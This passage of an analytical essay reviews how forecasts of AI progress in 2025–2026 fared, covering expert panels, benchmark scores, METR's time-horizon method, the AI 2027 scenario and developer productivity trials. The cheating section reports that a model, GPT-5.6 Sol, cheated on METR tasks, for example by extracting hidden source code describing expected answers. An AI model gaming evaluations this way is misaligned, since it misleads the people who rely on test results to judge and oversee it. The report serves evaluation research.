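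Outdated starting figures explain a good part of the two largest underestimates. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. They also put revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, when the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct figure would have given a forecast of about $21.8 billion, so the old number accounts for roughly 40% of the error. Adding the expected Cybench gain of 27 points to 45% gives 72%, which removes half the error in that forecast.

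The rest of the revenue error came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose about 4.8-fold in the year, while many respondents had extrapolated from past growth of two- to threefold. On Cybench, some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would draw attention to the models' hacking ability.

Some respondents reasoned about SWE-benchVerified that scores usually rise quickly towards a benchmark's maximum once they start to climb. Epoch AI was puzzled that this didn't happen, and doubted that faulty questions were the reason. Faulty questions now look like a more plausible explanation, because OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

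Most respondents already followed AI closely, since AI Digest found them mainly through X and its own newsletter. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually of five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had put that date at 2047. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Even this group greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue.

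Their success in forecasting benchmarks is little evidence of whether they are right about 2030. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmark questions as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

On each question, 35% to 40% of respondents also gave an 80% interval. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasts. For revenue, only 58% did. But each question compares many people's intervals with a single outcome, which tests calibration less well than comparing one person's intervals with many outcomes. If FrontierMath had ended the year at 70%, coverage on that question would have dropped sharply, though the forecasters would have been no less careful.

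AI Digest has since run a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited forecasts of benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and uplift (how much better or faster people work with AI than without it) for the end of 2026.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Established experts might well answer differently from the readers of an AI newsletter. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began a three-year monthly survey of a fixed group of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes a panel of 339 experts: 119 from policy organisations, 76 computer scientists, 76 from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel, known as LEAP, also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

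The early surveys showed no pattern of economists being more sceptical than people in industry. When the institute compared the expert groups, 7.8% of the differences were statistically significant, not much more than the 5% expected by chance. Superforecasters' and experts' forecasts were also closer to each other than in 2022. On questions about AI progress, they were statistically indistinguishable in 69% of cases, and where they differed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress.

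Many of LEAP's questions resolve by a published figure, such as the highest score on a benchmark. Others require judges. If mathematicians use AI to solve a famous problem, for example, five specialists must agree that the AI's contribution was original and important and that people probably could not have solved the problem without it. A few questions resolve by a vote of the panel, such as the one about general AI, which depends on whether more than half the panelists agree that it exists.

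The institute misreported one of its own forecasts. It had described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario, but the institute first reported the figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected that a share of votes is not a probability.

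The difference can be large. Suppose an expert expects 23% of the panel, on average, to choose the rapid scenario. If she is sure that the share will be exactly 23%, she sees no chance that half the panel will choose it. But her average would also be 23% if she saw a 46% chance that half the panel will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will.

### Early results from the panel

In LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark taken from programming contests. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks, according to the institute's report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

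That score is based on only 15 hard problems, the set for the third quarter of 2025, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's score is about 15% to 58%. On a set of this size, the experts' forecasts amount to about two problems solved in 2026 and five in 2030.

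Todd gives a higher figure for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025. Solving eight of 15 problems would give that score, so the two figures are consistent if a later result added three to GPT-5.2's five. But Todd doesn't name the model or the set of problems. When the benchmark first appeared, 53% was also the best score on its medium-difficulty problems, and no model had solved a hard one. The 33% figure is therefore safer to use.

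Even the lower score shows that the experts' forecast for 2026 was too low, because the question resolves to the highest score, which can no longer be below 33%. This rule also biases the result upward, since one lucky run on a small set can permanently raise it.

FrontierMath has many more problems, and the forecasts for it missed by more. In the panel's first surveys, 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected AI to saturate the benchmark by the end of 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most panelists, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents had correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. So a panel chosen for its expertise forecast this benchmark less accurately than a self-selected group of enthusiasts, even though the panel answered later and had more evidence.

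In the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was most of the increase that the median expert had forecast for the end of the year.

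The panel's expectations have risen modestly since it began. In the first and eighth surveys, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than a point.

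### Unsolved mathematics

AI's progress on unsolved math problems surprised forecasters more than any benchmark score. The best known are the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, by 2025. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked 277 of its experts how likely AI was to solve or substantially assist in solving one of these problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

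AI seems to have solved one of the problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in a solution that OpenAI published in September 2026. By October, Todd reports, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted such progress. When he made the forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

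Yet LEAP's question about 2027 should resolve as "no". A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. For a "yes" by the end of 2027, someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that he put the chance at only 2% because he had read these rules.

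The experts' 10% will therefore score fairly well, and Mayland's 2% even better, although AI seems to have done what the question was meant to measure. Someone certain in September 2025 that AI would solve the Navier–Stokes problem within about a year should still have answered close to zero for 2027. The forecasts for 2030 are more informative, but the rules affect them too. The Clay Institute took seven years after publication to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, and a similar delay would push a Navier–Stokes award past 2030. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median of both the experts and the other superforecasters.

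The reasons panelists gave are easier to judge than their numbers. Many with low forecasts cited the two-year wait, which was a sound argument. Others argued that current AI could not produce the new concepts that such problems require. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of them. That view proved wrong within 15 months. Many panelists with high forecasts relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. His statement was also the largest influence on Mayland's forecast. Hassabis was only a few months too early, but OpenAI found the solution.

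The AI researchers whom Grace's team surveyed in late 2024 had less evidence. Their median forecast for AI solving an important open math problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, was about 2054. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) places the turning point for AI in mathematics in the summer of 2025, some months after the survey. Clearer signs came in May 2026, when OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

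That median implies about a 4% chance of a result by September 2026, if the chance is the same every year until it happens. Because researchers disagree so much about dates, the true figure could be much higher. Other forecasters expected a solution sooner. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), only 17 people gave forecasts. Their median was December 2035 for a stricter event, in which AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

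### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the progress of the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In his view, a reader would have forecast well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

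By Todd's own count, three of his five forecasts for LEAP were within his stated ranges, and the other two, for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low. He expected a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, about twice what most panelists expected, and he thinks AI is on course to reach it. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

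Todd's revenue figures are especially useful because revenue is not a benchmark, so errors in forecasting it are less likely to reflect the same surprise as errors on benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Counting the AI Digest result, forecasters have underestimated revenue for two years. Todd's own median, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026, is the only one of his forecasts he thinks may be too high.

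Todd's ranking warrants caution because he chose which forecasts to include and had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, a view that faster progress supports. The misses on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and unsolved problems are also closely related, so they count for less than three independent errors would.

Todd wrote in October, but several of the forecasts were for the end of December. A forecast of the best score can be shown to be too low before its deadline, but not too high, so scoring the forecasts early favours finding underestimates.

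A different choice of forecasts gives nearly the opposite picture. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), edited anonymously at AI Forecast Ledger, covers the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five and judged only one correct, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk of xAI had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to be writing 90% of code. Prominent predictions tend to be bold, and five are too few to rank forecasters.

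These misses cast doubt on Todd's view that the leaders were only a little too optimistic. The leaders' most important forecasts are still unresolved. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. He gave no test for this, so people may still disagree after 2027 about whether he was right.

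## Trend extrapolation: time horizons and the AI 2027 scenario

Forecasters who use trend extrapolation extend a measured rate of change into the future. Unlike Amodei, they commit to numbers that others can check. The AI trend they cite most is METR's time horizon, which LEAP's panelists also forecast in their eighth survey. Some forecasts based on it predicted slower progress than occurred, and others predicted faster progress.

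### How METR computes a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method, which uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

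Each model attempts every task six times. After reviewers have checked the runs for cheating, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the model's predicted chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as t increases. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h/4^(1/b), the value of t at which the chance is 80%.

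METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at about 17 hours for 50% success and 3.1 hours for 80% success, which puts b at about 0.81. The curve then gives a 91% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a forty-hour task.

These chances are averages over tasks that vary widely. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

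A two-hour horizon refers to the time a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who know nothing about the project when they start, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours.

### From seven months to 3.6

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had come out in February with a horizon of roughly 50 minutes. At that rate, the longest horizon would double twice in the fourteen months to April 2026, reaching 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. Mythos Preview, a model from that month, had a measured horizon of about 17 hours. That is 4.35 doublings in fourteen months, or one every 3.2 months.

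The comparison is imperfect because METR changed its tasks in between. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate rose only from 56 minutes to 60, and starting from 60 would raise the projection to just four hours. If the new tasks raised Mythos Preview's estimate by the same percentage as GPT-5's, the old suite would have given it about 11 hours, still around three times the projection.

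METR warns that its task suite is unreliable above 16 hours. Mythos Preview's true time horizon could be well below or well above 17 hours, though even half that would be more than double the projection.

The projection depends heavily on which models the forecaster uses to measure the trend. The table shows projections from the same 50-minute starting point using several of METR's doubling times.

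| Models used for the trend | Task suite | Doubling time | Implied horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 7 months | 3.3 hours |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 5 hours |
| Since 2023 | January 2026 | 131 days | 8 hours |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 | 89 days | 23 hours |
| Recent models | November 2026 | 3.6 months | 12 hours |

Only the seven-month figure was well established in early 2025. METR had already suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had data from only six models. The other rows rely partly on later models.

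Some people expected time horizons to grow faster in 2025 than they did. In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, which was faster than before, but he saw no very large jump.

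Cotra made the opposite mistake five months later. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case progress had recently sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With ten months of the year left, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

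### The limits of the task suite

Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly all the tasks in a suite, the few it doesn't solve determine where its curve crosses 50%. Those are mostly long tasks, for which human completion times are the least certain. In the January 2026 suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

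Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people affect the time horizons more than the doubling time. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in these estimates included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

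The same multiple of human time adds more difficulty for AI in some ranges than in others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which makes the growth in time horizons over those years look more impressive than it was. This doesn't explain the rapid growth since then, because all of it has been above 30 minutes.

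Cheating has become a further problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
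|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge a single model, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as fresh evidence for the trend, because METR relied partly on the trend to reach it.

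### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published a new version of its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

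A working week is about 40 hours, which was the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Her forecast now looks somewhat low but not badly calibrated, although she made it for the old suite.

Models did much worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

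One explanation is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had accelerated since companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, but warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check. METR's new tests support that caution, but they don't yet help forecast when models will improve at judgement, because a single result of zero useful designs doesn't show a rate of improvement.

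Data from inside AI companies also suggest that METR's figures overstate what models can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use with METR-style horizons. Naam estimated these horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

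METR had warned of such gaps. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and it has found similar exponential growth in other fields from different starting points. If horizons for real research grew at the same rate, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months, or five doublings of 3.6 months each. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend imply. Four months of data from one company are too few to show whether this will continue, but if it does, the delay will keep growing and the benchmark trend will become a poor guide to when AI can do the work.

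### AI 2027 and its grades

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI fully automating coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence, far beyond the best human experts, by the end of that year. It relies partly on METR's time horizon and includes many numerical predictions so that people can check them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, which is 1 if events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 if they moved half as fast. For example, valuations in the scenario reached $500 billion two months after its publication. OpenAI took about six months to reach that valuation, which would make the multiplier roughly a third.

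Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, though the figure depends on how the results are combined. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures. By July, with more data, their preliminary estimate had risen to about 75%.

AI 2027 overestimated progress most on SWE-bench Verified and on uplift in software research. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Uplift was behind mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annual revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion.

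The time horizon forecast received two grades because the graph published with the AI 2027 scenario contained an error. The 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the underlying model. Readers in April 2025 saw the faster curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, while 1.04 is more informative about whether the forecasting method worked.

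At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of its final year become 32, and the 33 months to the end of that year become 51. Full coding automation would then come in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, the dates would be August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

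None of this tests the authors' calibration, because a scenario describes one possible course of events without assigning probabilities. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace shows that the scenario was too fast, but not how surprised its authors should have been.

### Revisions in both directions

At the start of 2026, the AI 2027 team was forecasting much later dates than those in its scenario. It moved its forecasts earlier in April and again in August. The table shows its median dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

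| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the April change. METR's new suite showed faster growth, and the latest models continued that trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

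That last change, a threefold cut in the time horizon required for automated coding, was a judgement and was not based on the measured trend. The cut is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling it brings the forecast date forward by more than six months. The forecasters acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does.

They also disagree with others about how much the doublings will speed up. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, the times add up to 4/0.1, or 40 months, after which the horizon would be infinite. If each takes only 5% less, the total is 80 months. It is hard to tell 5% from 10% using a few years of noisy data, but the choice can move the predicted date by years.

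By August they preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume in their simplest model that the extra speed from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold uplift:

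time needed = 5 months × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The weak point is the starting figure for uplift, since METR's trial of developers had found only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's employees reported 4 in an internal survey. Time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates, which encouraged the forecasters, but their ranges remained very wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from June 2027 to October 2070. They now estimate that real progress is 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

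### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

The largest revision followed within three months. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews.

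METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

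Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall pace of progress requires a far larger increase in the speed of research. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods used to contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, arrives at a labour uplift of perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

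Few people had expected this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the project's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. If METR's estimate is right, it is strong evidence against the model.

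*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder because it requires AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously put even odds on it arriving before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also estimate that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whereas in February they had judged it to be behind.

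Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also took their old model, kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and got a median of February 2027. That figure deserves less weight because it comes from an unusual subset of simulations from a model that had just failed. The forecasters are still unsure why the model was wrong.

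### Objections to the estimate

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. According to Cotra, the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz says they also include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

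Redaction also limited what the public knew in August, when Anthropic said in a report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but privately called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

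The public evidence is weaker than the headline "twice as fast" suggests. METR's figure of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analysis choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, part of the acceleration is measurement error.

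The scores might also reflect a single jump. Mowshowitz writes that, looking only at public models, one could argue that progress jumped with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models continued to rise quickly afterwards, which rules out a simple return to the old pace. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted quite well. A forecaster who treats a one-off jump as part of the trend will project too much progress into 2027.

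The index measures well-specified tasks, and two weeks later METR found in its own tests that models were weak at designing useful evaluations. An AI that replaces every human researcher would presumably have to do this kind of work well.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research is now closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up has already happened, which is evidence against the economists who thought a shortage of computing power would prevent it. The shortage could still slow progress later, when researchers have more ideas than they can test.

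Davidson's doubt applies more to what happens after automation than to the 2027 date. Lifland and colleagues still get a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 when they assume that the recent pace continues without further acceleration. An error in the pace itself would affect their date more. If the true figure is nearer 1.4 than 1.9, the same extrapolation would give a later year.

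## Forecasts of AI's usefulness at work and what adopters did

AI often advanced faster on benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 than forecasters expected. But some of the best-documented errors in predicting how much AI would help at work have been overestimates.

### The 2025 trial of experienced developers

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much time AI saved skilled programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude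 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

The trial measured the effect of AI as a change in working time:

S = (mean time with AI allowed / mean time with AI forbidden) − 1

An S of −50% means AI halves the time a task takes, and +100% means AI doubles it. The table includes a follow-up that METR began in August 2025.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | |
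| Economists' forecast | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | |
| Measured, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but in the first trial it made the work take longer. The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts had read a detailed description of the study and could earn at least $50 each for an accurate answer. The developers were good at judging how long tasks would take, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6 both with and without AI. But they were wrong about whether AI helped, and afterwards still believed it had saved them a fifth of their time.

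Earlier trials had given the experts reason for optimism. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked programmers to write a simple web server as fast as they could, and those with GitHub Copilot were 56% faster. A model's training data probably includes many such servers. METR's developers were changing projects they knew well, which had strict quality standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The experts may have generalised from easy tasks to hard ones, although METR's trial did not test why they were wrong.

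The experts' forecasts missed the result of a single trial, and another group of developers might have produced a different one. A reanalysis on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, assumed that the effect of AI varies between groups as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, 95% of repeat trials would find developers taking between 55% less time and 193% more with AI. The experts' forecasts are inside that range, though the reanalysis put the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. The trial is good evidence that the experts were too confident that AI would help in this setting, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general.

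### Newer models and a trial that stopped working

The 19% slowdown is also out of date. In February 2026 METR reported the follow-up, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR estimated that the returning developers worked about 1.2 times as fast with AI, and the new ones 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers who valued AI most were avoiding the experiment.

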